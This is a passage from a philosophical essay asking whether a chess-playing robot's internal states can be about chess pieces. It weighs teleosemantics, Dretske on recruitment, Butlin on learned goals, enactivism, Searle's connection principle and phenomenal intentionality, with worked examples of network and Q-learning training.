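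A chess robot could satisfy all of these conditions. OpenChessRobot can move a knight from many squares in many positions, whereas an arm that replayed the same movement from g1 to f3 whatever stood there would fail the first condition. The states of OpenChessRobot's network carry information about the pieces. The stored position also mirrors the board, because the entries in its line of text follow the order of the squares, and the chess engine relies on that order.

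Some critics think these requirements are too easy to meet. Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics in general implies that bacteria and plants have representations, where these add nothing to the explanation of what the organism does. Shea defends a moderately permissive view. Peter Schulte narrows the theory by counting a perceptual state as a representation only if the system can keep track of a property despite changes in how it looks, such as an object's size at different distances. A network that can recognise a knight from many angles has at least some of this ability.

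### One step of training

Natural selection works on populations that reproduce, and a network has no offspring. Neander's 1991 definition of function, which refers to genotypes and the reproductive success of ancestors, would not cover a network. But few teleosemanticists rely on evolution alone. David Papineau, for example, also appeals to learning. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, argues that selection doesn't require copying, only that some items persist and others do not because of what they do. This would cover connections in a brain.

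A much simplified version of the label-trained robot can show whether training is like that. Suppose its network only has to tell knights from bishops, and its last stage receives two internal signals. The *outline* signal is 1 if the picture contains the outline of a horse's head and −1 if it does not. The *light* signal is 1 if the picture is dim and −1 if it is bright. The network multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results to get a score *z*, and turns the score into a probability *p* that the piece is a knight:

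z = (outline weight × outline) + (light weight × light)

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

By chance, the outline weight begins at 0 and the light weight at −1. The network therefore classifies every piece in dim light as a bishop, whatever its shape.

The first training photograph shows a knight in dim light. Both signals are 1, so *z* is −1 and *p* is 0.27, and the network classifies the photograph as "bishop". A person has labelled it "knight", which counts as a probability of 1, so the error is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. The training program multiplies this error by each signal and adds half the result to that signal's weight, so both weights rise by 0.37. The network would still classify the same photograph as a bishop, but by a smaller margin, with *p* at 0.43.

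So far the light signal has gained as much as the outline signal, although it is unrelated to the kind of piece. Their gains begin to differ over the next three photographs.

| Photograph | Probability of "knight" before the correction | Outline weight after it | Light weight after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, dim | 0.27 | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| Bishop, dim | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.77 |
| Knight, bright | 0.78 | 0.61 | −0.88 |
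| Bishop, bright | 0.57 | 0.89 | −0.60 |

The weight on the outline rises every time because the outline always agrees with the label. The weight on the light moves back and forth, and shrinks towards zero if the program repeats the four photographs many times. In a full network, the program also corrects the earlier weights that produce the outline signal, so the detector improves too.

The outline signal controls the finished network's answer because, during training, it carried information about which piece was in the picture. This is the form of explanation that teleosemantics requires. Although the program adjusts a single network rather than selecting among rivals, training seems close enough to selection to give a state a function, at least for anyone who already accepts that learning can do so.

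The arithmetic does not determine what the function is. If every knight had been in dim light and every bishop in bright light, the two weights would have risen by equal amounts, and training would have favoured the light as much as the outline. The correction also came from the written label, not the piece. If the labeller had written "bishop" under a knight by mistake, the program would have changed both weights in the opposite direction.

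The approach can be summarised by a formula from discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend: a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect accurately. This explains why only the label is about anything, even though the label and the piece supply equal information about each other. The training program adjusted the label to fit the pieces, not the reverse. But if the optimiser has to be a mind with purposes, the account explains one kind of aboutness by another. Natural selection avoids this problem because it is not a mind, but engineers chose the training program and the photographs.

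### Two conditions for a network

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), whom Harnad criticised for thinking that a robot body is unnecessary, base their case on teleosemantics. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them link a word to other words, to sensory images, to a database or to another speaker's use of it, and so lead only to further representations. They argue that the problem concerns the fifth, *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

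The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding:

- the system's internal state stands in an appropriate causal-informational relation to the world;
- a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Every effect carries information about its cause, so the first condition is easy to satisfy, and the second mostly determines what a state is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the second condition to argue that a system doesn't need a body for its states to be about things in the world. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, then often train it further on people's judgements of its answers. If the judges prefer accurate answers, this training favours internal states that help the model produce them. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is,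 so those states acquire the function of tracking the world, even though the model has never had a camera or an arm.

Having a body is not enough either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a robot carries them out. The model's weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails, so the robot's contact with objects adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Training on images may not help. CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, succeeds whenever it finds the right pair. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this task selects for states that track anything beyond the match.

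The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that further training, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has aboutness, when the model was already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs and whether its states are about anything are separate questions. That seems right, since the frog's simple signal can be about something, and Stockfish's superb play doesn't show that its states are about anything. Their argument is weaker on the role of the judges. When the judges share a false belief, training favours answers that agree with it, as it favoured the wrong answer when the labeller misnamed a knight. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that the aim was accuracy, but then the judges' aim helps to fix the function.

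In a 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière return to robots, discussing systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these systems on images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training preserves at least some internal states because they lead the robot to actions that achieve the intended result. The reward-trained chess robot is an even clearer case, because a record of a movement shows the network what to do, much as a label does. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that such states may not match any human concept, and that in a system built from several parts it can be unclear which part has the content.

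### Functions that come from the designer

A trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designers intended it to. Such functions cannot explain original aboutness, since an intention is already about something. The objection to applying teleosemantics to robots is that all their functions are like the trackpad's. If so, people set the standard of correctness for the knight label, just as the owners of a drinks machine do when they decide which coin it should accept.

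Wojciech Kryszak, a commenter on the blog post, pressed this objection using the example of a PID controller, a common device that holds a quantity such as temperature steady by responding to the gap between its actual and desired values. Engineers adjust the controller's settings until it works well, just as they adjust a network's weights. In both cases, he argues, a human decides what counts as success.

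Millikan argues that some things have *derived* functions, which they get from the functions of whatever produced them. An octopus changes its skin to match its surroundings, including surroundings that no octopus has met before. Selection favoured the mechanism that does this, so camouflage is its direct function. Each pattern the mechanism produces has the derived function of hiding the octopus against its current patch of seabed, even if no earlier pattern looked like it. Millikan explains learned concepts similarly. People may have inherited a mechanism for recognising faces, and when someone uses it to learn a neighbour's face, the new ability has the function of recognising that neighbour, though the neighbour played no part in human evolution.

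One can extend this reasoning from the octopus to the engineer. Selection and learning gave engineers the ability to plan, and what they build to a plan has a function derived from that ability. It doesn't follow that the robot's aboutness is borrowed, as a printed diagram's is. If a derived function always meant borrowed aboutness, the aboutness of a thought about one's neighbour would be borrowed too. But the analogy is imperfect, because the octopus's pattern and mechanism belong to one animal and help to keep it alive, while the engineer and the robot are separate and the robot may serve only the engineer.

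A better reply appeals to the robot's training. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish whether a state has meaning of its own from how it got that meaning. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts about it are about uranium no matter how anyone interprets them. Likewise, engineers may choose a robot's reward without knowing which internal states will lead to it. If the engineers all forgot about the project, an explanation of why the robot has its knight-detecting state would still have to mention knights.

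This reply doesn't clearly exclude the PID controller. A defender may have to accept that the controller's internal signal is about the temperature in the same thin sense. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that having a state with content makes a system conscious or gives it understanding.

Shepherds chose which dogs to breed, much as people choose what counts as success for the robot, yet nobody concludes that a sheepdog's sight of a sheep gets its aboutness from the shepherd. The comparison is limited, because dogs could see sheep before shepherds bred them, whereas the network could detect nothing until people trained it. The objector can also still ask whose success it is when the robot gets its reward, which leads to the view that the robot must have goals of its own.

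### What the label means in the first three robots

The hand-coded robot was not trained, so its functions have to come from its programmers. Shea allows this, and Millikan's notion of derived functions could account for it. If the robot works like Gambit and tracks pieces by their moves, the chess engine and the arm use its record. The engine can choose legal moves only if the piece recorded as a knight is a knight in the game, so on Millikan's approach the record means "knight". If someone sets up the board with bishops on the knights' starting squares, the robot will record them as knights. That record is wrong on Millikan's approach, although by Fodor's test it would be right. The standard of error still comes from what the programmers wanted the robot to do.

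The three versions give different results for the label-trained robot. Neander's applies most easily, provided that training can stand in for evolution, because training made the network respond to certain shapes. The label then means something like "horse-headed piece", so the robot is right when it applies the label to a child's toy horse on g1. Millikan's version requires the producer and the consumer to have adapted to each other, but the network finished learning before anyone connected it to the engine and the arm. They work together only because the engineers planned it. On Shea's version, training stabilised correct labelling but not successful play.

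Coelho Mollo and Millière's doubt about CLIP also applies here to some extent, since the network learned to match pictures with labels. It applies less if the labellers looked carefully and tried to be right, because then the labels resemble judgements of accuracy. The case for reference is weaker if the network was trained only on computer-rendered pictures, because its training involved no wooden knight. Brief training on real pieces could change that, since Coelho Mollo and Millière think even a short learning history begins to establish the relevant functions.

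In the reward-trained robot, seeing and moving developed together, so it has a producer and a consumer in Millikan's sense. Its successes involved real pieces, and nobody told it which internal state should stand for a knight. On her theory, the state is about whatever had to be in front of the arm for the movement to earn its reward. If that was a piece with the knight's role in the game, the robot makes a mistake when it takes a toy horse that the players aren't using as a knight for one, or when it ignores a bottle cap that they have agreed to use as one. On Neander's theory, neither is a mistake, because the state is about a shape. If the robot trained only with standard sets, every piece with the knight's role also had its shape, and Fodor's complaint about the frog applies here too. The reward may also have depended on something that chess players never think about. If the robot had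 to distinguish knights mainly because they need a lower grip than the other pieces, the state might be about pieces that need a low grip, and it would be correct when it occurred in response to a bishop with its top broken off.

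## The view that the robot must have goals of its own

Engineers chose what counts as success for the reward-trained robot, and it makes no obvious difference to the robot whether a knight ends up on f3. Some philosophers conclude that the robot's internal signal is about the knight only for the engineers. On their view, the signal would be about the knight for the robot only if the robot used it to pursue something that mattered to the robot. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) applied a similar condition to computers in general. He denied that they deal with information in the true sense, because he held that symbols count as information only if they are relevant to whatever manipulates them.

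How much the view asks of a robot depends on what counts as a goal. The word can mean at least three things:

- A *control goal* is a state that a system keeps returning to by correcting departures from it. A thermostat has the control goal of a certain room temperature.
- A *learned goal* is an outcome that has shaped what a system does, because the system came to repeat whatever led to that outcome.
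- A system has a *survival stake* if it will cease to exist unless it acts in the right way. Every animal has one.

### Pebbles that keep track of sheep

The least demanding version of the view requires only a control goal. A well-known parable about a shepherd supports it. He drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep goes out to pasture, removes one whenever a sheep comes back, and keeps searching until the bucket is empty. No special power ties the pebbles to the sheep, though other characters puzzle over what it could be. The number of pebbles matches the number of sheep still out, and the shepherd uses the match to get them all home.

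The shepherd uses the pebble count to bring every sheep home. If two sheep squeeze through the gate together and he drops only one pebble in the bucket, he will go to bed with a sheep still outside. He therefore has a reason to call the count wrong, even though we could say that the bucket correctly counts groups of sheep, just as we could say that the knight label correctly indicates "knight or badly lit bishop".

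So far the pebbles have only derived aboutness, because the shepherd decided what they stand for. We can replace him with a machine that drops a pebble in the bucket when a sheep brushes against a flap of cloth, and that searches the pasture until its count reaches zero. The count now guides the search even if nobody looks in the bucket, just as the knight label guides the chess robot's arm. Requiring that a representation guide behavior is a weak requirement. It excludes tree rings, which guide nothing, but not thermostats, and somebody still built the machine to get their sheep back.

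A related proposal, from discussions of AI alignment, concerns how a system keeps a signal tied to something distant. When a laptop shows that its battery is at 84%, the reading indicates what number a program received, what the battery's circuit calculated and how much charge is left. The link to the charge is the easiest to break, because drift or poor calibration can disrupt it without affecting the others. The laptop corrects for some of these disturbances. According to the proposal, these corrections determine what the reading is supposed to track, and a system is more autonomous the more of them it can make itself.

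OpenChessRobot does some work of this kind, using printed markers and repeat pictures to help keep its labels matched to the right pieces. It leaves the hardest cases to its operator, so it is only partly autonomous. Even a robot that never needed an operator might do all this work only because its engineers wanted accurate labels.

### What wags the dog's tail

In his 1985 lecture *Machines and the Mental*, Dretske asked for more than control. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, discusses the lecture's main example, a police dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near and causes the wagging. Dretske accepted that this state means that marijuana is present, but denied that the dog believes it. In his words, "it isn't this content that wags the tail." When a person smells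 marijuana and wags a finger to signal it, the content of the person's state does help explain the movement. Dretske put robots in the same class as the dog.

It is hard to see how content could explain movement, since muscles respond to nerve impulses whatever those impulses are about. Dretske answered with the example of a doorbell. The correlation between ringing and visitors gives the sound its meaning. Repeated exposure to that correlation changes how a person processes the sound, and so changes what the person does on hearing it.

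Beckermann objects that the reasoning in this example also applies to dogs. His dog Hasso has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen, and runs there when he hears it. Beckermann also doubts that the meaning makes any difference to behavior. If Hasso's owner decides to ring the bell only when it rains, the bell now means rain, but Hasso will still run to the kitchen. Similarly, if manufacturers swapped the shapes of knights and bishops overnight, the chess robot's knight label would then indicate bishops, but its arm would grip and lift as before.

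### Recruiting an indicator

Dretske developed a better answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich explain it in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) with the example of a friend's garage door that opens on hot days. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and a motor lifts the door. In Dretske's terms, the heat is the *triggering cause*, which sets the process going. But the heat doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The *structuring cause* explains that, and it might be that the friend wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

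On Dretske's theory, content belongs to the structuring cause. Suppose that a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Before training, some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but the state has no effect on the paw. Because the reward depends on the light, the state gradually gains control of the paw. Dretske calls this *recruitment*. The state now causes the movement because it indicated the light, and it thereby acquires the function of indicating the light. If it later occurs when the light is off, it misrepresents. A thermostat's metal strip also controls the furnace because of what it indicates, but an engineer noticed that correlation and made the connection, whereas in the rat the connection formed through learning.

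The theory can account for Hasso's case. The bell's past correlation with food explains why he goes to the kitchen when he hears it, and his owner's new habit cannot change that past. But the theory now seems to imply that trained dogs have at least simple beliefs, which Dretske had denied in 1985.

One might still worry that content plays no causal part when the robot acts, just as a brick's having been made in Hoboken plays no part in its breaking a window. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, takes this comparison from Dretske, who replied in 1990 that content explains why one *type* of event causes another, even if it doesn't explain any single occurrence. Lalor thinks this concedes too much, because what an agent does is more than a movement of its body. A woman running from a rhino and a woman running an Olympic race may move in the same way while doing different things. Likewise,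 the same joint movements could carry a knight to f3 or, over an empty table, carry nothing, so an explanation of how the knight got to f3 has to mention the knight.

Critics have also doubted the theory as a whole. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function doesn't produce representation, although he thinks parts of it point towards a better theory. Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's theory fits what neuroscientists know about conditioning but is a poor model of human thought. Its failure as a model of human thought matters less here, since a robot could refer to a knight without thinking as people do.

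In the label-trained robot, an internal pattern came to produce the output "white knight" because it indicated knights. This looks like recruitment, but the pattern controls only a label. Programmers connected the label to the arm, so the structuring cause of the arm's movement is a human plan, as with the garage door. In the reward-trained robot, the internal state gained control of the gripper through success with real pieces, much as the rat's state gained control of its paw. If it did so because it indicated knights, its content helps explain why the arm moves as it does.

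### When a machine has a goal

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, would meet them and so count as an agent, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. A heart has a function but doesn't seem to pursue anything either. Butlin attributes functions to the features that learning or selection has preserved in a system, and goals to the system as a whole.

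The difference comes from how the system learned. AlexNet learned from correct answers, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives numerical rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions affect what it encounters next, so it can learn actions that bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible. Butlin holds that a system is an agent, and has goals, only if this sort of learning has shaped its outputs.

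*Q-learning*, one of his examples, stores an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action. After acting, the program calculates an error:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action just taken)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the chess robot grips a knight and then carries it to f3. It gets a reward of 1 if the knight arrives and nothing for the grip. The values of both actions start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program adds half of each error to the value of the action just taken.

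| Attempt | Result | Value of gripping afterwards | Value of carrying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | knight reaches f3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | knight reaches f3 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | knight falls on the way | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 4 | knight reaches f3 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

On the second attempt gripping gains value, because it leads to a situation in which carrying has already been rewarded. When the knight falls on the third attempt, the error for carrying is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Gripping still gains value on that attempt, because the program updates it before the fall, but it loses some on the next. The program thus raises or lowers the value of earlier actions according to the results of later ones, which is how gripping comes to serve a goal beyond the grip itself.

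By this standard the label-trained robot has no goals, because its network learned the way AlexNet did. The hand-coded robot has none either, because it didn't learn. This is true even if it plans ahead, as long as programmers supplied the model it plans with. The reward-trained robot has a goal if its training involved sequences of actions. By Butlin's reasoning, it would have no goal if it only chose one grip for each picture, got an immediate reward, and its choice didn't affect the next picture.

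Butlin also considers a system that learns to copy a reinforcement learner from examples of its behaviour. He denies that the copy is an agent, because the consequences of actions played no part in its own learning. A chess robot that learned from recordings of the reward-trained robot would therefore have no goals, even if nobody could tell the two apart during a game. But Butlin still counts a reinforcement learner as an agent after engineers stop it from learning, because its past learning explains what it does.

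Dretske himself claimed in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks in *Explaining Behavior*. The claim would be more plausible if "artificial" meant that engineers had specified every connection, but they did not do this for the reward-trained robot.

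Butlin sets representation aside, so his account leaves open whether any state of the robot is about a knight. It also doesn't require an agent to choose its own reward. The reward-trained robot's goal is its own in the sense that the goal explains the robot's behaviour as a whole, even though engineers chose it.

### The gripper drops the knight

Suppose the robot tries to move its knight from g1 to f3 at the start of a game, but the knight slips out of the gripper and lands upright on g3. The robot has failed, though it may not have misrepresented anything. The string g1f310000 is a command, so it is unfulfilled rather than false. If the program has already recorded a knight on f3, that record is false. But if the next picture produces the label "empty" for f3 and "white knight" for g3, both labels are correct.

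If the hand-coded robot works like Gambit, it could update its record to show the knight on f3 and then find f3 empty with its depth camera. It would register a problem only if its programmers had told it to compare the record with the camera's reading. Otherwise it would play on with a false record, and only a person would notice. If it did make the comparison and stop, it would be applying its programmers' standard.

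The label-trained robot can use OpenChessRobot's check for legal moves. No legal move takes a knight from g1 to g3, so the program halts. The check would have missed a knight that landed on h3 by mistake, because that move is legal. To catch that, the program would need to compare the new position with the move it had chosen. In either case the network's settings stay the same. The mismatch is an error for the program in the weak sense that a cold room is an error for a thermostat, but it is not a setback to any goal the network has learned.

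If the reward-trained robot is still learning, the fall produces the error of −0.75 and makes the robot less likely to carry a knight that way again. Once its makers have frozen it, the robot doesn't learn from the fall, but it may pick the knight up and try again if similar recoveries earned rewards in training. On Butlin's account, the fall is a failure for the robot because it is a failure by the standard that shaped the robot's actions. The frozen robot's accidental duplicate would make the same second attempt, but on his account it has no goals until it learns something itself.

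But a failed action doesn't establish that a label was wrong. The robot might have dropped a correctly labelled knight because its fingers were slippery, or dropped a bishop because it had mislabelled the piece as a knight and used the wrong grip. The number could be −0.75 in both cases. To tell them apart, the robot would need another way of checking what it had been holding, such as a second picture.

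The cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard requires that a system be able to detect its own errors. If only an observer could discover that the robot's label was wrong, the error would exist for the observer and not for the robot. *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order* makes the more general demand that any capacity we attribute to a system should arise from processes available to that system.

The program that halts over g3 seems to meet Bickhard's requirement, because it detects a conflict between the board and the rules. But the labels have to mean something before they can conflict with the rules, and the engineers supplied those meanings. Bickhard avoids this problem by starting with what a system anticipates from its own actions. When the gripper closes around a piece, its fingers should meet resistance. If the piece slips out, the resistance disappears, and the robot can respond to that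 without already representing a knight or a mistake. This works well for "something I can hold", but less clearly for "knight", since a knight and a bishop of the same width would resist the fingers equally.

Bickhard's requirement also cannot apply to every error. A frog that swallows a poisonous insect may die before anything in it registers a mistake. The requirement is more plausible if the system needs only a general ability to detect its errors.

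### Robots that don't mind

None of these robots cares whether it drops the knight. Haugeland, who wrote on aboutness with Dennett, complained that computers don't give a damn. A person who drops a knight during a game usually corrects the mistake because the game matters to her. The robot tries again because of its stored values, and if engineers had rewarded it for dropping knights, it would drop them just as readily.

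The last point is weaker than it looks, because people can also come to care about strange things, and what they care about depends on an upbringing they did not choose. A defender of Haugeland has to explain how caring about an outcome differs from pursuing it, and the explanation can't depend on who set the outcome.

*Enactivism* explains minds through the activity of living things in their surroundings, and it offers one account of how a thing can have goals of its own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses it to make and repair its own parts. If it stops making and repairing them, it falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whether or not anyone else takes an interest in it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) describe a common view that agency belongs to living systems because the way their parts work together gives them a special power over themselves.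 Their own account emphasises control and hierarchy.

The chess robot doesn't maintain itself in this sense. We could let it monitor its battery and drive to a charger, but unlike a starved bacterium, a robot with a flat battery can start again later. An interest in electricity also wouldn't give the robot an interest in knights. Engineers would have to connect the two, perhaps by supplying power only after a correct move.

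### Whether a stake adds content

Suppose that engineers make that change to the reward-trained robot after its training has ended. Mislabelling a bishop can now make the robot lose power, and a long run of mistakes could damage it permanently. Yet the label would still seem to be correct and incorrect in the same cases as before. The engineers could also give a survival stake to a robot whose knight label switched on at random. Mistakes would then threaten that robot's survival, but its label wouldn't be about anything. So although a stake may explain why a robot would care about a knight, it doesn't seem to explain what makes a state of the robot about a knight.

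Human perception supports the same conclusion. A spectator who doesn't care about a chess game can still see a knight on f3, or mistake a bishop for a knight. An enactivist could reply that she can see the pieces only because she is a living creature that had to find its way around, and that a mind as a whole must have interests even if many of its states don't serve them. The enactivist's view would then be consistent with the example, but it would no longer explain why a particular state is about a knight rather than a bishop.

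Learned goals help with that question, because the robot's rewards may have depended on telling knights from bishops. But teleosemantics already uses this reward history, and it does not require that anything matter to the robot.

A defender of this view can argue that aboutness *for the robot* needs more than a standard of correctness, because a label could be correct and still mean nothing to the robot. If a label means something to the robot whenever the robot uses it to achieve a learned goal, the reward-trained robot may already qualify. If the robot must feel the difference between success and failure, then neither a learned goal nor a stake in its own survival is enough, and the defender has to argue that aboutness depends on consciousness.

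## The view that only conscious or living systems have aboutness

Searle calls original aboutness *intrinsic*. A woman's state of seeing a knight on a chessboard has it, whereas a printed diagram has only derived aboutness. A dry lawn has neither kind, and we call it thirsty only because it behaves somewhat as if it were. Searle calls this *as-if* aboutness. On his view, "the robot thinks there is a knight on g1" is only as-if talk, like "the thermostat thinks the room is cold".

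Searle holds that neurons cause real mental states, so an artificial system could have such states only if its causal powers equalled the relevant powers of the brain. It would not have to be made of living tissue, just as an aeroplane can fly without feathers. Being alive isn't enough, since grass is alive but has no mental states, and he argues that simulating a brain isn't enough either. He imagines using a gym full of boys to simulate one way cocaine works, which is by interfering with the reabsorption of a chemical messenger in the brain. The boys play the messenger molecules, desks play the receptors, and witches playing cocaine push the boys away from the desks. Searle's point is that the gym would not get high however accurate the simulation was.

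But simulating some processes reproduces them. A simulated calculator really adds, for instance, and the gym example doesn't show whether aboutness is more like a drug's effect or more like addition. Searle also cannot say which of the brain's powers matter, so engineers cannot learn from his account what to look for in a robot.

### Beliefs during sleep

A chess player in dreamless sleep still believes that knights can jump over other pieces, which is hard to explain if aboutness requires consciousness. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, answers with the *connection principle*, which holds that an unconscious state can have intrinsic aboutness only if it is accessible in principle to consciousness. The player's belief meets this condition because she could wake up and think about knights.

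His argument relies on *aspectual shape*, the way in which a state represents its object. One can think of the same piece as the knight on g1 or as the piece with the chipped ear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a simplified version of the argument:

1. Every state that has aboutness has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
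3. So every state that has aboutness is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

The second step is the doubtful one. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore object that Searle's only support for this step is that he can think of nothing else that would separate original aboutness from imitations. OpenChessRobot also seems to be a partial counterexample. Its program uses the label "white knight" to work out where the piece may move, and the result would be the same if the knight's ear were chipped. The label's role therefore fits "knight" better than "piece with a chipped ear". Searle could reply that a role cannot distinguish between two aspects that always occur together, which is the problem behind the argument from determinacy below.

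The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks the principle concedes too much. In *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, a draft from about 2002, he imagines a hard disk implanted under someone's ribs, so that facts stored on it come to mind as easily as memories. The disk has no mental content before it is connected. Connecting it while the person is in dreamless sleep enables it to produce conscious thoughts, but it is hard to believe that the disk itself suddenly acquires mental content. Strawson concludes that the sleeper's brain has none at that moment either. We can truly say that she believes knights jump, but this only describes what she is disposed to think and do.

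### Conscious experience as the source

Searle's principle belongs to a wider programme that makes consciousness the basis of all aboutness. *Phenomenal intentionality* is aboutness that a state has because of what it is like to be in that state. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that it pervades human mental life. In one example, someone has an experience of seeing a picture hanging crooked. They imagine a second creature whose experience has always felt exactly the same, though it might be a brain in a vat. Each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of the creature having it. They conclude that how an experience feels determines what it would take for the experience to be accurate, regardless of the creature's surroundings.

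Most supporters of the programme hold that every actual state with aboutness gets it either from its own conscious character or at least partly from other states that are conscious. They disagree about how many states belong to the second group. Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has a certain content if a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would be disposed to assign it that content. Angela Mendelovici holds that only conscious states have genuine aboutness.

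One motive for the programme is dissatisfaction with causal theories. Woodward writes that causal relations alone cannot give aboutness to the things they relate. Even if a state reliably tracks knights, it seems mysterious why this should make knights present to anyone's mind. By contrast, it is hard to conceive of someone having a reddish experience without thereby representing red. But a defender of causal theories can answer that a state can be about something without making it present to a mind.

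### The argument from determinacy

A more precise argument starts from an example that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. It runs as follows:

1. A person can think about rabbits and not about undetached rabbit parts, meaning ears, legs and so on that are still joined together.
2. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts. Both have the same effects on the eyes and call for the same behaviour. A Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not tell which of them the person was thinking about.
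3. So physical and functional facts do not settle what the thought is about.
4. Thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts.
5. So conscious experience settles what the thought is about.

This problem is harder to solve for the chess robot than the problem of the badly lit bishop. An engineer can put a bishop in the shade and see what the robot does. But showing the robot a knight always means showing it undetached knight parts too, so no training could reward it for responding to one and not the other.

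A critic of the second step might object that White starts with two knights but many knight parts, and the program's rules about pieces fit only the first number. The traditional reply is that we can reinterpret the counting too, so that "two" counts groups of joined parts. This answers the objection, but it also makes the indeterminacy look harmless, since the robot would make the same moves under either interpretation.

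The fourth step assumes that thoughts have a feel of their own, beyond the words and images that accompany them. Horgan and Tienson point out that "Visiting relatives can be boring" has two meanings, and that hearing it one way feels different from hearing it the other, although the sounds are the same. They also note that someone in a woodshop may reach for a tool in a cabinet, aware of where it is, without putting this into words. Robert Wilson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tried a similar experiment on himself. When he first thought that George Bush was president, he had images of a speech on CNN. When he had the same thought again after a short break, he noticed nothing distinctive. Introspection seems unlikely to settle whether thoughts have their own feel, and Mendelovici herself thinks that this feel is too thin to supply all the content we normally attribute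 to thoughts.

The argument also implies a form of dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. If the physical facts do not determine what a thought is about, but experience does, then the physical facts do not determine what the experience is like. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, objects to the argument for related reasons, although he too thinks that consciousness grounds the content of belief. Anyone confident that the mind is physical has a reason to reject the third step, or to accept that human thoughts are less determinate than they seem. Strawson takes the second option, replying that no determinacy exists beyond what experience and the other non-mysterious facts about a person provide.

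### A knight or a knight-shaped surface

Experience may not settle even simpler questions. Suppose that what looks like a knight on g1 is a hollow front, like stage scenery. The player's experience could be about a knight, and so mistaken, or about a knight-shaped surface, and so correct. Horgan and Tienson's treatment of the picture favours the first answer. If the person looking at it discovered it was a hologram, she would conclude that her experience had misled her. The player would presumably conclude the same if she picked up the piece and found it had no back.

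That is plausible, but a robot could make the same discovery. Its gripper would close on too little wood, and it could then correct its label. If the experience is about a solid object because such checks are possible, then the checks explain its content and the feeling may be unnecessary. Horgan and Tienson would say that the checks only reveal what the experience already presented. Their claim seems hard to test, because the player and a suitably programmed robot would make the same corrections.

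Visual experience also cannot show that a piece has the knight's role in the game, since an unused toy horse could look identical. If the player's state is about a *chess* knight, her thoughts must supply that part of its content. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, find too little reason to think that experience determines even the beliefs people form through perception, and more reason to doubt that it determines their other thoughts.

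Experience is not enough for reference to something real either. Strawson describes two people with exactly the same experience of thinking about a statue. One has seen the statue on Easter Island, while a freak brain disturbance caused the other's experience. Only the first person is thinking about that statue, and the only relevant difference is the cause. On this account, a person needs a causal link as well as experience to refer to a knight, and the chess robot already has the causal link.

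### Unconscious vision

When a player reaches for a knight, her fingers open to about the right width before they touch it. Cognitive scientists explain such movements partly by states in the dorsal stream, a brain pathway that helps guide the hand. They say these states represent features of objects, although the player could not become aware of the states. If these scientists are right, aboutness does not require even potential consciousness, and the robot's lack of experience would not by itself prevent its states from being about the knight.

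Searle and Mendelovici reply that such states have no real aboutness. Mendelovici thinks this view hardly conflicts with cognitive science, because everyone can agree that the states track objects, help guide movement and have no feel, and that it is useful to treat them as if they represented things. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, similarly doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious states count as mental. But if as-if content can explain how a hand grasps a knight, it can also explain how the robot's arm does, which makes it less important to deny that these states have real aboutness.

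David Bourget and David Pitt suggest instead that some of these states may be conscious without our being aware of them. That keeps the link between aboutness and consciousness, but makes it harder to be sure that the robot has no experience. If people can have experiences they don't notice, the lack of any report from the robot would be only weak evidence that it has none.
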